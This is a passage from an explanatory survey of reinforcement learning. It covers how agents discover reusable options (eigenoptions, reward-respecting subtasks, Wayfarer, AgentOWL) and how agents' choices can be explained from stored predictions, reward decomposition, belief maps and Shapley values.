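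The doorway is an obvious subgoal, and the researchers trained two options for reaching it. One takes the shortest path, through the grey area. The other was also trained on the main reward along the way, so it takes the longer path. Planning with the longer-path option was much faster than planning with the four ordinary moves alone, but planning with the shortest-path option was slower.

### Subtasks that respect the main reward

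Sutton and colleagues call the task behind the better option a reward-respecting subtask. An option trained only on the main reward would simply head for the goal, so it needs a reason to stop at the doorway. The researchers provide one by adding a bonus to the estimated value V of the state in which the option stops:

stopping value = V(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) · xᵢ(s)

Here xᵢ(s) is the amount of feature i in state s, such as 1 at the doorway and 0 elsewhere. The weight wᵢ is the feature's current contribution to the value, and w̄ᵢ is one of the highest levels this weight reaches over time. The option prepares the agent for times when the feature is worth a lot. If the weight never changed, the agent could learn it once and would not need to plan with the option.

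The bonus weight w̄ᵢ determines how much reward the option gives up to reach the feature. The option goes round the grey area when w̄ᵢ is 1 and takes the shortest path through it when w̄ᵢ is 100. At a discount of 0.99, each step of delay reduces the bonus by about 1%, which at a weight of 100 is roughly the penalty for a step in the grey area. Planning was still faster with the option for an intermediate weight of 10 than with the shortest-path option.

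These options have the current reward built into their policies. If the grey area became harmless, the stored option would still go round it. A model that stored features would correctly predict the length of the detour and evaluate it using the new rewards, but the option could not take the shortcut. The agent would have to retrain the option or plan that part of the route with ordinary moves.

### Eigenoptions

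Eigenoptions leave the main reward out altogether. Machado and colleagues derive them from the successor representation in five steps:

1. The agent moves at random and learns the successor representation.
2. It computes the eigenvectors of this table. Each eigenvector assigns a number e(s) to every state.
3. For each eigenvector, it defines an intrinsic reward of e(s′) − e(s) for moving from s to s′.
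4. It learns a policy that maximises this reward, with an extra "stop" action worth 0.
5. The resulting option may start wherever some action is worth more than 0, and it stops everywhere else.

Suppose three rooms lie in a row, and an agent that walks into an outer wall stays where it is. If the agent moves left or right at random, the eigenvectors are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1). The vector (1, 1, 1) gives no reward for any move, so it is useless. The vector (1, 0, −1) gives a reward of 1 for each move to the left, which produces the option "go to the leftmost room". The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so the agent can also use (−1, 0, 1), which leads to the rightmost room. The vector (−1, 2, −1) leads to the middle room, and (1, −2, 1) leads from the middle to one of the ends.

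In larger environments, the leading eigenvectors tend to produce the longest options, which connect distant regions. In a grid of four rooms, for example, the first useful pair of options leads to opposite corners. Long options help an agent explore because a random walk rarely crosses several rooms.

Machado and colleagues tested this with episodes of 100 steps in the four rooms, too short for the agent to see every cell in one episode. After each episode, the agent updated its successor representation and added one eigenoption that led towards rarely visited places. It chose an option 5% of the time and an ordinary move otherwise. Over 100 runs, it took an average of 2,301 steps to visit every cell, compared with 27,032 for a random walk. A random walk is a weak baseline, but the result shows that options can help an agent gather the experience it needs to find more options.

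Eigenoptions do not depend on the reward, so they remain valid when it changes. But they may also leave out information that matters for the reward. In the two-hall world, for example, an eigenoption based on the halls cannot represent the difference between fetching coffee and fetching a parcel.

In *Feature Specialization and Clustering Improves Hierarchical Subtask Learning*, Van Stralen, Kim and colleagues train one group of features to predict rewards and another to predict the next state, then derive options from each group separately. In a grid with moving opponents, their agent learned faster and performed better than agents with ordinary eigenoptions. The improvement in Atari games was smaller, partly because the method learns its features from random play, which covers little of a large game.

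### Learning options end to end

An agent can also learn options without subtasks. The option-critic method starts with random options and adjusts their policies and stop conditions to increase the main reward. This removes the need to choose subgoals, but it doesn't guarantee that each option is useful by itself.

Sutton and colleagues compared four methods, each supplying four options, in a larger grid with four rooms, where moves went in the intended direction two thirds of the time. The agent learned models of the options and planned with them in the same way for each method. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions and option-critic options. Planning with ordinary moves alone started more slowly than planning with eigenoptions but ended slightly ahead of all four methods. That lead may not mean much, because the comparison used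 the agent's own estimates of value, many of which ended up above the highest possible true value.

The option-critic agent learned to reach the goal by a nearly optimal route, but it learned only about states on its usual routes. Elsewhere, some of its options looked like random policies. The planner considered every state, so it often relied on options where they were poor. Training the options on the main reward made them work together on one task, but that was not enough to make them reusable.

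The reward-respecting and shortest-path options had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers chose the four doorways as their subgoals, while the eigenoption and option-critic methods had to find their own. Sutton and colleagues describe their approach as only a partial solution to option discovery, since it leaves open which features to pursue.

### The option keyboard

An agent can also combine stored options into new behaviours without further learning. The option keyboard does this with reward weights. In the version for eigenoptions that Machado and colleagues describe, the agent learns what each option would earn under its own intrinsic reward and under those of all the other options. For new weights w, it then calculates

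value(i, a) = Σ wⱼ · qᵢⱼ(s, a)

where qᵢⱼ(s, a) is the discounted amount of reward j that the agent would earn by taking action a and then following option i. It then chooses its action by GPI, with the intrinsic rewards as features. The combined option stops when no action is worth more than 0.

Suppose an agent in a large square room has one option for walking to the east wall and another for walking to the north wall. Each option's intrinsic reward is 1 for a step towards its wall and −1 for a step away. Weights of (1, 1) on the east and north rewards take the agent to the north-east corner, because when it reaches one wall, it can still gain reward by following the other option. Weights of (1, −1) take it to the south-east corner, although neither stored option ever goes south. This is because a step south earns a weighted reward of 1, and following the east option afterwards doesn't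 undo that gain.

Weights of (−1, −1) should lead the agent to the south-west corner, but they fail in the middle of the room. After a step south or west, the agent could only follow one of the stored options, and both lose reward for several steps under these weights. Every action therefore seems to be worth less than 0, so the combined option stops at once. Storing options for the south and west walls as well solves the problem. Eigenoptions provide these opposite options when the agent uses both signs of each eigenvector.

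With the option keyboard, an agent does not have to learn every useful behaviour separately, but it must store a set of values for each option under each reward. With d options and d rewards, that makes d² sets, or 10,000 for 100 options and 100 rewards.

### Discovered options in ten Atari games

Most of these experiments took place in small grids. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, apply the ideas behind eigenoptions to video games that the agent sees as images. Their agent, Wayfarer, trains three networks at the same time:

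- The representation network looks for features that change slowly during play, which approximate the eigenvectors used for eigenoptions. Since a countdown timer also changes slowly, the network has to predict the agent's actions from pairs of images, which favours features that the agent can influence.
- The skill network learns two options for each feature, one that raises it and one that lowers it.
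- The main network learns the value of each option and ordinary action under the game's reward, and chooses between them.

The evaluation used ten games on which progress had been unusually slow, with five runs of 200 million frames per game. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, Wayfarer's median score was 0.69 and its mean was 0.54. It outperformed Rainbow and IQN, two stronger successors to DQN, and roughly matched DreamerV3, which learns a model and collects experience from several copies of a game. No agent scored above zero in *Pitfall!*.

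Lintunen and Machado also trained a version without options for 100 million frames, with three runs per game. The full agent's median score was 2.51 times that version's, but its mean was only 1.21 times as high. The mean depends more on games with very high scores, where the options probably added less. Another version used options only to explore and didn't learn their values. It was competitive in the games that are hardest to explore, but worse overall.

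The evidence that options can be reused in new places is more anecdotal. It comes from two options learned early in training on *Montezuma's Revenge*, when the agent had seen only the first room. One moved the agent right and down ladders, and the other moved it left along ropes. Both did the same in rooms the agent had never visited, and avoided deadly skulls there. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often options transfer.

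Wayfarer's options also change with its representation, so a useful behaviour may not stay available under the same option. The main network reduces this risk by learning the values of the ordinary actions taken during an option. In one run of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent relied on options in newly discovered rooms and mostly on ordinary actions in familiar ones. Much of what the agent discovers through options therefore ends up in an ordinary value function, which goes out of date when the reward changes.

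### Subgoals that depend on part of the screen

Many methods define a subgoal as an entire state. If a robot picked up a cup once, it could achieve the same subgoal again only by also returning every other object on the table to its earlier position. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) want the agent's subgoal to include only the details that made the original event interesting.

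Their agent estimates how novel each image is. When novelty rises sharply, it compares the new image with less novel ones from about the same time to find the features responsible. In the simpler games, it replaces one feature at a time with its earlier version. Suppose an image has a novelty of 0.9 after the agent picks up a key. If restoring the key's earlier version lowers the novelty to 0.2, but restoring the old background leaves it at 0.9, the agent attributes the rise to the key. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the researchers use a pretrained program to divide the image into objects and a different method to estimate how much each object contributes to the novelty.

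The agent then stores the relevant parts of the image as the subgoal. The new option stops when the screen matches these parts again, whatever the rest of it looks like. The option may start wherever the agent estimates a high enough chance of success.

Bagaria and colleagues tested the method in a maze with a locked door, an image-based version of Taxi, and *Montezuma's Revenge*, with five random seeds each. It achieved the highest final return in all three. A baseline that used the same procedure but required the whole screen to match outperformed exploration without options only in the maze. That requirement is very strict, since a change in the displayed score can prevent a match, but the comparison supports the idea that an option is more useful when its subgoal leaves out irrelevant details.

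In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a subgoal matched a median of 71.4 different states. A person can view each subgoal as boxes drawn on the screen, which makes mistakes visible. One subgoal required the player to pick up a key with exactly one life left, and others depended on enemies that moved outside the agent's control.

A subgoal that applies in many places still needs a policy that works in those places. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) describes policies whose inputs are predictions of outcomes that matter in many tasks, rather than coordinates or images. An option for unlocking doors could then respond to the prediction that a key will fit, regardless of the door's colour. The manuscript presents the work as it stood in June 2021.

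This kind of input can leave out differences that matter later. Suppose two junctions give the same predictions, but turning left leads to an exit at one and a dead end at the other. The agent can't tell which way to turn unless it remembers how it arrived. Vereecken and colleagues prove that a related representation permits optimal transfer, but only between tasks where a fixed sequence of actions does as well as a policy that reacts to each state. They also learned options from demonstrations and report that these options considerably sped up learning in new tasks.

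### Options and a world model written as code

*Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentOWL, an agent that is given a list of named goals at the start, such as touching a particular ladder or stacking a red block on a green one. It learns an option for each goal, and later options can call earlier ones. If it makes no progress, a language model picks a goal the agent can already achieve as an intermediate step.

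AgentOWL also learns a model that predicts which goals will be true when an option stops. A language model writes this model as many short Python programs, each of which predicts one aspect of the result. The agent learns a weight for each program and multiplies their predictions:

p(outcome) ∝ p₁(outcome)^θ₁ · p₂(outcome)^θ₂ · …

Suppose one program gives a door a 90% chance of being open afterwards, and another gives it 20%. If both have a weight of 1, the products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for open and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for closed, so the combined chance that the door is open is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%. If the second program proves unreliable, its weight can fall towards 0, which moves the chance back towards 90%. Before it has much data, the agent assumes that an option usually achieves its own goal and doesn't affect the other goals.

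The agent trains a policy inside this model and uses that policy to guide exploration in the real environment. It gradually relies less on this guidance, so that errors in the model don't permanently limit the option.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested AgentOWL in three difficult Atari games and on a simulated block-stacking robot, with three random seeds. They counted an option as learned when it succeeded in more than half of its last 100 attempts. AgentOWL learned the most options at most training budgets, although some simpler methods had learned more early in training. In *Pitfall!*, it was the only method to learn several of the more distant goals within five million steps.

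Two further experiments tested whether AgentOWL could combine options in new situations. In *Private Eye*, moving the starting point reduced its success rates on three familiar goals to between 1% and 26%. Once given one new option for returning to the old starting point, it achieved all three goals in every attempt without further training. In the block-stacking test, the agents trained on 15 of 16 starting layouts. On the remaining layout, AgentOWL succeeded in all 100 attempts, while DQN succeeded in 73%. However, AgentOWL had already encountered each block's position in that layout, though not all of them together.

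AgentOWL depends on researchers to choose the goals, usually arrange them by difficulty, and describe each state as a list of objects instead of an image. Its options are still neural networks. Other systems also use language models to write the policies as code. A person can read this code line by line, but its result also depends on the environment and on any learned components it calls.

### Sutton's OaK proposal

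Sutton's proposed architecture, OaK (short for "Options and Knowledge"), would have the agent find its own features, subtasks, options and models. Sutton and colleagues outline it at the end of their work on reward-respecting subtasks. In their experiments, they define a subtask, and the agent learns an option for it, learns a model of the option and plans with that model. OaK would add a first step that constructs features, and would run all the steps continuously.

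The later steps would also influence the earlier ones. For example, if an option for reaching the doorway never improved a plan, the agent could stop using the doorway as a subgoal and try another feature. This might solve the problem of choosing features, but the agent needs a way to judge how much each one contributes to planning. Sutton and colleagues say the necessary methods have not been invented yet.

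They also suggest that an agent could calculate models of long options, such as "left, then right", from models of shorter ones, which they regard as a form of reasoning. Sutton presented the architecture in an invited talk at NeurIPS in December 2025. Piriyakulkij and colleagues cite the talk when discussing the "one-step trap", the difficulty of planning far ahead with a model that describes only single steps.

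Recent agents contain parts of this design. Wayfarer improves its features and options continuously, but it doesn't plan with models of the options or choose features by how useful their options turn out to be. AgentOWL learns option models and uses them to guide its behaviour, but people supply its goals.

### What a person can learn from an option

An option gives a person more to inspect than a single value does, but how much depends on how the agent found it.

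| Kind of option | Where it may start | Where it stops | What a person can see of its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-respecting | Anywhere | Where stopping is worth at least as much as continuing | The feature it pursues and the size of the bonus |
| Eigenoption | Where it can still increase its eigenvector's value | At a peak of the eigenvector | A map of the eigenvector, if the environment is small enough to draw |
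| Wayfarer's | Anywhere | At random, with a fixed probability per step | Its behaviour when someone runs it |
| Bagaria and colleagues' | Where success seems likely enough | When selected parts of the screen match | Boxes around those parts |
| AgentOWL's | Anywhere | When it reaches its goal or runs out of time | The name of the goal |

Wayfarer's stop condition doesn't indicate what an option is for, so Lintunen and Machado disabled stopping and watched what the options did. In *Private Eye*, one option steered the player through streets and secret passages for almost two minutes. Early in training, it had learned to reach a gun the player needs, which takes about 600 correct decisions with ordinary actions. Watching an option shows only what it does from the chosen starting points, and it may behave differently from others.

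Clear start and stop conditions don't show how the agent gets from one to the other. In the two-room grid, the shortest-path and reward-respecting options can both take the agent from the start to the doorway, but only the shortest-path option crosses the grey area. This difference is in their policies, and a model would show it if someone had thought to include a count of steps in the grey area. In AgentOWL, a person can also trace the named options that an option calls, down to the level where a network chooses individual moves.

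An option's model predicts averages, so different patterns of outcomes can produce the same prediction. An option that collects two coffees on average may collect two every time, or four half the time and none otherwise. The model can also be wrong in states that the agent rarely visited while learning it. Anyone can check the prediction by running the option, but if the policy is a neural network, the option's name and model do not explain why the policy selected a particular action.

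## Explaining a choice from stored predictions

If an agent stores predictions of each action's results, a person can compare two actions by subtracting one set of predictions from the other. The subtraction is easy, but it is harder to ensure that the agent used those predictions to choose, and to find out whether seeing them helps people understand the agent.

### Subtracting one future from another

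A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this action rather than that one?" with the differences between their predicted outcomes. The procedure is:

1. Subtract the predicted features of the rejected action from those of the chosen one.
2. Multiply each difference by its reward weight. The results add up to the agent's preference, the gap between the two values.
3. Keep the smallest set of features in favour of the chosen action that outweighs everything against it.

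Suppose the owner of the two-hall agent asks why it goes left in hall A when coffees and parcels are both worth 1. If the agent always goes right afterwards, its successor features are (2, 1.5) for left and (0, 2.5) for right. The difference is (2, −1), so going left brings two more coffees and one fewer parcel. At weights of (1, 1), these contribute 2 and −1, so left is worth 1 more than right. The coffees outweigh the missing parcel, so "two more coffees" is a sufficient reason. The owner can also work out that left stays the better move as long as a coffee is worth more than half a parcel.

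Researchers call the result of the last step a minimal sufficient explanation. It is more useful when there are many features. Suppose one action's advantages over another are 4 from coffees, 3 from parcels and 1 from newspapers, and its disadvantages are 5 from extra battery use and 1 from a longer trip, for a total of 6. To find the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the disadvantages, a program can add the advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds 6. Coffees alone give 4, and coffees and parcels together give 7, so these two are enough. This explanation leaves out newspapers, which weren't needed, but it also leaves out battery use, the largest single factor. A reader who wants to know how close the decision was needs the full list.

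In the two-hall world, the difference would still be (2, −1) if the agent always went left afterwards, because both moves lead to hall B and whatever the agent collects there cancels out. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) proposes that agents learn only how the futures of their actions differ. An ordinary predictive model also uses data and network capacity to learn what is the same for every action, which can't change which action is best. In hall A, we could subtract the average of the two predictions, (1, 2), which leaves (1, −0.5) for left and (−1, 0.5) for right. At prices of (1, 1), left is still worth 1 more than right. An agent that stored only these numbers could explain why it prefers left, but it couldn't tell its owner how many coffees to expect.

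### Splitting the reward by type

The simplest way to get parts that add up to a value is to divide the reward itself. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), split the reward into types that people can name, and the agent learns a separate value for each:

R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The sums run over the reward types c. The agent still takes the action with the highest total, so the parts fully account for its choice. Juozapaitis and colleagues also applied minimal sufficient explanations to these parts. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reproduces an example from a robot that works alongside people. A bar chart shows how much one action related to the robot's speed gains or loses over another on each of four types of reward.

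At prices of (1, 1), the coffee and parcel values in the two-hall world equal the successor features. At other prices they differ, because each value includes its price. If coffee was worthless while the agent was learning, its coffee value is 0 whether a trip brings no coffees or ten. The same applies to anything that never earned a reward, such as energy use in many tasks. To ask about such quantities, a person needs predictions of the amounts themselves. Learning separate values also requires the designer to split the reward before the agent starts learning, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes.

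Splitting the reward by type doesn't show when it will arrive. Saulières lists a 2024 method by Towers and colleagues in which the agent predicts its expected reward at each of the next n steps. For the best plan in the two-hall world, such an agent would predict 2 and then 3, instead of a single value of 3.5.

### Putting the predictions inside the decision rule

Reward decomposition requires parts that add up. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, allow other combinations. Their embedded self-prediction (ESP) model predicts features that people can name, such as energy use or time spent in a region, and calculates each action's value from these predictions alone:

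Q(s, a) = C( ψ(s, a) )

The combining function C is a neural network that turns the list of predictions into one number. In the earlier examples, C just multiplied ψ by the prices. Lin and colleagues call the predictions general value functions, but they are also successor features.

The model is "embedded" because the agent computes values only from its predictions. If an engineer instead trained the predictions beside an ordinary value network, the agent might choose for different reasons. The predicted differences would then describe the consequences of the choice but not why the agent made it. "Self-prediction" means that ψ describes the agent's own policy, which takes the action with the highest Q.

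This makes training circular, because the policy depends on the predictions and the predictions describe the policy. The training algorithm, ESP-DQN, makes two updates for each recorded step:

```
move ψ(s, a)        towards  φ + γ · ψ_old(s′, a′)
move C( ψ(s, a) )   towards  r + β · C_old( ψ_old(s′, a′) )
```

Here "old" marks copies of the networks that change only slowly or occasionally, and a′ is the action with the highest value under those copies. The features and the reward can have separate discounts, γ and β. The first update changes only the prediction network, and the second changes only the combining function. An error in predicting reward therefore never alters the coffee prediction, which remains a prediction of coffee. Simple SFs trains ψ on the error in the value, so that error can change what ψ predicts.

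Lin and colleagues prove that a version with tables instead of networks finds the best policy if it refreshes the old copies rarely enough and the features are informative enough. The features are informative enough if any two state-action pairs with nearly the same predictions after an update also have the same updated value. The guarantee does not hold with neural networks, as is also the case for DQN.

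### Weights for a combination that isn't a sum

When C is a neural network, features have no fixed prices. An extra coffee may matter a great deal in one situation and hardly at all in another. Lin and colleagues therefore calculate weights for each comparison with integrated gradients, a method originally developed to score how much each input matters to a network's output. It moves in a straight line from the predictions of the rejected action, x_b, to those of the chosen one, x_a, and averages the slope of C along the way:

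weightᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂xᵢ ( x_b + α · (x_a − x_b) ) dα

Suppose the owner of the two-hall agent wants coffees and parcels together, and C multiplies the two predictions. Left, with (2, 1.5), is worth 3, and right, with (0, 2.5), is worth 0. The slope for coffees equals the number of parcels, which falls from 2.5 to 1.5 along the line from right to left and averages 2. The slope for parcels equals the number of coffees, which rises from 0 to 2 and averages 1. Left has 2 more coffees and 1 fewer parcel than right, so coffees contribute 2 × 2 = 4 and parcels 1 × (−1) = −1, which adds up to the preference of 3. Using only the slopes at the chosen action, 1.5 and 2, would have given 3 − 2 = 1. The researchers approximated the average with 30 points along the line in their experiments.

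Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if the weighted differences add up exactly to the preference. This condition is weaker than the word "sound" suggests, because a single equation can't determine two weights. In the example, a weight of 1.5 for coffees and 0 for parcels would also give 3, so the choice of weights depends partly on the method.

A sound explanation can also use the wrong features. Suppose coffee is worthless, parcels are worth 1, and the agent predicts only the total number of items. Its best plan is to go right twice. In hall A, going right then brings 2.5 items and is worth 2.5, while going left brings 3.5 items and is worth 1.5. The four moves all have different predictions, so a flexible enough C can learn every value correctly. The sound explanation for going right is that it brings one fewer item, with a weight of −1 per item. The real reason is the extra parcel,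 which can't appear in the explanation because nobody defined a feature for parcels.

### Three test domains

Lin and colleagues propose a general scheme for choosing features. Some features describe how a run ends, such as whether the cart left the track. Others describe what happens before the end, using variables that define the state or the reward. If a variable has a few meaningful ranges, each range becomes a yes-or-no feature, and the agent predicts how long the variable will spend in that range. Otherwise, the feature is the variable's change from one step to the next, and the agent predicts how much the variable will change in future. They accept that hand-made features are controversial in deep learning, but argue that suitable ones often exist already.

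They tested the scheme in two standard control problems and in Tug of War, a strategy game they built in StarCraft II. They trained each agent ten times from scratch and compared it with two versions of DQN. One had the same two-part network but received no features to predict, and the other fed the state directly into the combining network.

| Domain | Task | What the ESP agent predicts | Performance against DQN |
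|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Land a spacecraft with three thrusters | Distance, velocity, tilt, leg position, engine use, safe landing | No significant difference by the end |
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | Time in safe ranges, or changes in position, angle and speed | No significant difference by the end |
| Tug of War | Buy military units for two lanes and destroy an enemy base | 17 or 131 features, including damage by each type of unit | As good or better |

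In Tug of War, the ESP agent with 17 features consistently reached a win rate of nearly 100%, while the DQN agent with the same network consistently failed to learn. Lin and colleagues suspect that passing all its information through 17 numbers was too restrictive for the DQN agent. The ESP agent had the same bottleneck, but its designers had helped decide what the 17 numbers should represent. The result shows that named features need not reduce performance and can sometimes help, although making the agent explainable this way required that extra work from the designers.

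To check the predictions, the researchers repeatedly simulated the agent's policy from a set of test states and compared the outcomes with what the agent had predicted. The mean squared error was small by the end of training in all three domains. In CartPole it first rose sharply, because an untrained agent drops the pole almost at once, and such short futures are easier to predict than the longer ones that come with training. But the test states came from the agent's own runs, so the check included few of the situations that the agent rarely enters. A low average error can also hide bad predictions at the moments that matter. The Tug of War agent with 131 features sometimes predicted a negative number of surviving units.

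### The left edge and the undefended lane

Many of the explanations agreed with common sense. In one Lunar Lander state, the craft was falling fast and rotating clockwise, and the left engine would have sped up the rotation. The agent preferred the main engine to the left one because of its predictions about velocity and landing, and the landing feature alone was enough to explain the preference.

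Other explanations helped the researchers diagnose flaws in the agent. In CartPole, they chose a state where the cart was near the right end of the track and moving towards it, with the pole almost upright. The agent pushed left, mainly because of the cart's position. They then mirrored the state, so the cart was approaching the left end. The agent should have pushed right, but it pushed left again. This time the minimal sufficient explanation concerned the pole's angle, and the agent gave too little weight to the boundary. It had presumably seen few such situations in training, so Lin and colleagues recommend training it more on the left side.

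The flaw in Tug of War appeared against an opponent that the agent hadn't trained against. When a large enemy force attacked the bottom lane, the agent had enough money to defend it but bought only one building there, and lost the base and the game. The researchers compared this purchase with a larger one in the same lane. The agent predicted that the larger purchase would defend the base, but it gave more weight to the damage it expected to do in the top lane, apparently with units it would buy later from its savings. Its training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack, and the researchers suggest training against more varied opponents.

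People could have noticed both mistakes without an explanation, since the cart moved towards the edge and the base fell. The explanations helped identify the cause. In the strategy game, they showed that the agent had foreseen the benefit of defending but undervalued it, whereas someone watching the game might have concluded that the agent hadn't foreseen the attack. But the researchers selected and interpreted these examples themselves. They ran no user study and left it to future work to test whether explanations help other people find flaws.

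### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues explain choices by the states an agent expects to visit. Because they argue that nobody can reliably recover an intended outcome after training, their agent learns a belief map, H, alongside its Q-values:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η · [ 1(s, a) + γ · H(s′, a′) − H(s, a) ]

Here 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and zeros elsewhere, and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value in s′. This is the usual update for counting future visits. The researchers' contribution is to run it alongside Q-learning, with the same experience and learning rate, so that the map always matches the values.

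In the two-hall world, the four moves in order are A-left, A-right, B-left and B-right, with rewards of (2, 1, 1, 3). Suppose η is 1, both tables start at zero, and the agent goes left twice. After the first run, the map for going left in hall A is (1, 0, 0, 0). Multiplying it by the rewards gives 2, which matches the value the agent has stored. After the second run, the map is (1, 0, 0.5, 0) and the value is 2.5. The earlier value of 2 was wrong because the agent had not yet taken hall B into account, as the zeros for both hall B moves in the first map show.

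Yau and colleagues prove by induction that this match always holds for tables. Both tables start at zero, so the map times the rewards equals the value at first. Each update multiplies the old entry by 1 − η and adds η times the new target. If the tables matched before the update, the map's target times the rewards is r + γ · Q(s′, a′), which is also the target for Q, so the updated entries match too.

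The proof assumes that the reward for each state and action stays fixed. If coffee becomes worthless, the rewards are (0, 1, 0, 3), and the map (1, 0, 0.5, 0) gives 0 while the stored value is still 2.5. That 0 is the correct new value for "always left", but the map accounts for the stored 2.5 only with the old rewards. Random rewards also cause a problem, which the researchers handled in blackjack by adding separate states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing, so that each final state had a definite reward.

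The proof's first step fails for neural networks because they start with random weights instead of zeros. The later steps fail too, because each update to a network changes its output for many states, and the map network may change differently from the value network. Yau and colleagues therefore warn that a DQN agent's map may show the wrong intention. Engineers could then make harmful corrections, or investigators could blame the wrong party after an accident. In an ESP model, the values always match the predictions because the agent calculates the values from the predictions, though the predictions can be wrong.

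The researchers tested belief maps in three small environments:

- In blackjack, an agent with a total of 10 against a dealer's 7 expected to keep drawing until it had a high total. Its map had a peak at 20, because so many cards are worth ten.
- In CartPole, the map differed from a simulation of the same agent. The simulation always produced the same run, but the agent saw only which of 162 coarse cells the cart and pole were in, so it was less certain of the future.
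- In Taxi, the maps at first overlaid several possible routes, including the way to the passenger and the way back. As the taxi moved on, they narrowed to the shortest path.

Subtracting one action's map from another's gives a contrastive explanation in terms of places. In Taxi, one such comparison showed that the second-best action would have left the car stuck where it was. In the two-hall world, the best plan's maps from hall A are (1, 0, 0, 0.5) for left and (0, 1, 0, 0.5) for right. Left minus right is (1, −1, 0, 0), and multiplying this by the original rewards gives 2 − 1 = 1, the same preference for left as before.

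A map with an entry for every state is readable only in environments with few states. Yau and colleagues suggest making maps of concepts instead, so that a chess program could explain a move as leading to a pinned knight. Such a map would hold predictions of named features, much like those of an ESP model.

### Explaining by the present state

Saulières divides methods for explaining a single action into two groups. One group, with 31 works, explains an action by its expected outcomes and includes reward decomposition, ESP models and belief maps. The other, with 54 works, explains it by feature importance, meaning how much different parts of the current state influence the action. A "feature" here is an input the agent observes, such as a pixel, rather than something it collects.

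Most work on feature importance uses saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to the agent. One method blurs a small patch of the image and measures how much the agent's policy or estimated value changes. In an example from Ms. Pac-Man, the agent moved right, and the map highlighted Ms. Pac-Man and the pills on the path to her right. A viewer could only guess that the agent expected to eat the pills, because the map contains no prediction that would confirm this.

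Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for a result among its contributors. A contributor's Shapley value is the average change in the result when it joins, taken over every order in which the contributors could join one at a time. In a parliament where three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats, any two form a majority, so each party gets a third of the credit. To explain an agent, researchers treat its inputs as the contributors, but they still have to decide what counts as the result.

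*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that dividing a state's predicted value among its features can be a misleading way to explain an agent's choice. In a small grid where the best move is always north, going north is worth 8 from the two lower cells and 9 from the two upper ones. If the agent's coordinates are unknown, the predicted value is the average, 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row reduces this to 8, so the row gets a credit of −0.5. But the agent would go north and earn 8 from there whether it knew the row or not. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an optimal player always draws, so every square gets zero credit, even the two squares that show the player must block.

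Their alternative measures how much the agent would earn without an input. In the two-hall world, the only input is which hall the agent is in. An agent that follows the best plan earns 3.5 from hall A. If it couldn't tell the halls apart when making its first move, it would go left or right with equal probability, because it spends equal time in each hall. Its return would average (3.5 + 2.5) / 2 = 3, so knowing the hall is worth 0.5. The owner learns from this that the agent needs to know where it is, but learns nothing about coffee. The difference of (2, −1) covers coffee and parcels but not what the agent has to observe.

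The two approaches could work together. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes explanations of an agent's behaviour, its outcomes and its predictions. The last category covers any prediction about the agent's future, so an engineer could ask which inputs raised its coffee prediction. The calculation is slow because it needs a result for every subset of inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this problem for all three kinds of explanation.

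### Whether explanations help people

An explanation can account exactly for a preference and still not help the person who reads it. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested this with 124 non-experts, using an agent in a simple real-time strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars for the different types of predicted reward, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. The researchers then scored the participants' understanding of how the agent worked, called their mental models.

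Participants who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). When *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't, the bars also made a significant difference (p = 0.012), and saliency maps had a similar effect. The published test statistics imply that seeing the bars accounted for only about 5% of the variation in scores, and that seeing both explanations rather than neither accounted for about 12%.

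The researchers think this suggests that each type of explanation has its own strengths. But both comparisons include the group that saw both types, so a benefit from the combination could make either type look effective by itself. The study is good evidence for showing people predicted rewards together with saliency maps, but weaker evidence for showing them predicted rewards alone. According to the 2022 survey, such explanations may help laypeople see how rewards influence an agent, but people need more than this to act on the explanations.

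Saulières counts 238 works that directly concern explainable reinforcement learning. Only 55 of them (23%) include a user study. The same number compare their explanations with those of another method, so it is often unclear which method a developer should choose.

A study's design also limits what it can show. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) compares how well people understand agents' preferences when given reward decomposition, COViz, or both. COViz shows what would have happened after a different action. In one study, each participant saw only one type of explanation, so learning from one type could not affect responses to another, but differences between participants make the results of this design noisier. In a second study, every participant saw all the types and could say which they preferred, but learning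 from one type could affect responses to the next.

Understanding why an agent made one choice also doesn't ensure that someone can predict its next one. Someone who saw Lin and colleagues' explanation for the cart near the right edge would correctly learn that the agent was avoiding the boundary. They would probably then expect, incorrectly, that it would push right at the left edge.

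## Testing whether knowledge and reward are separate

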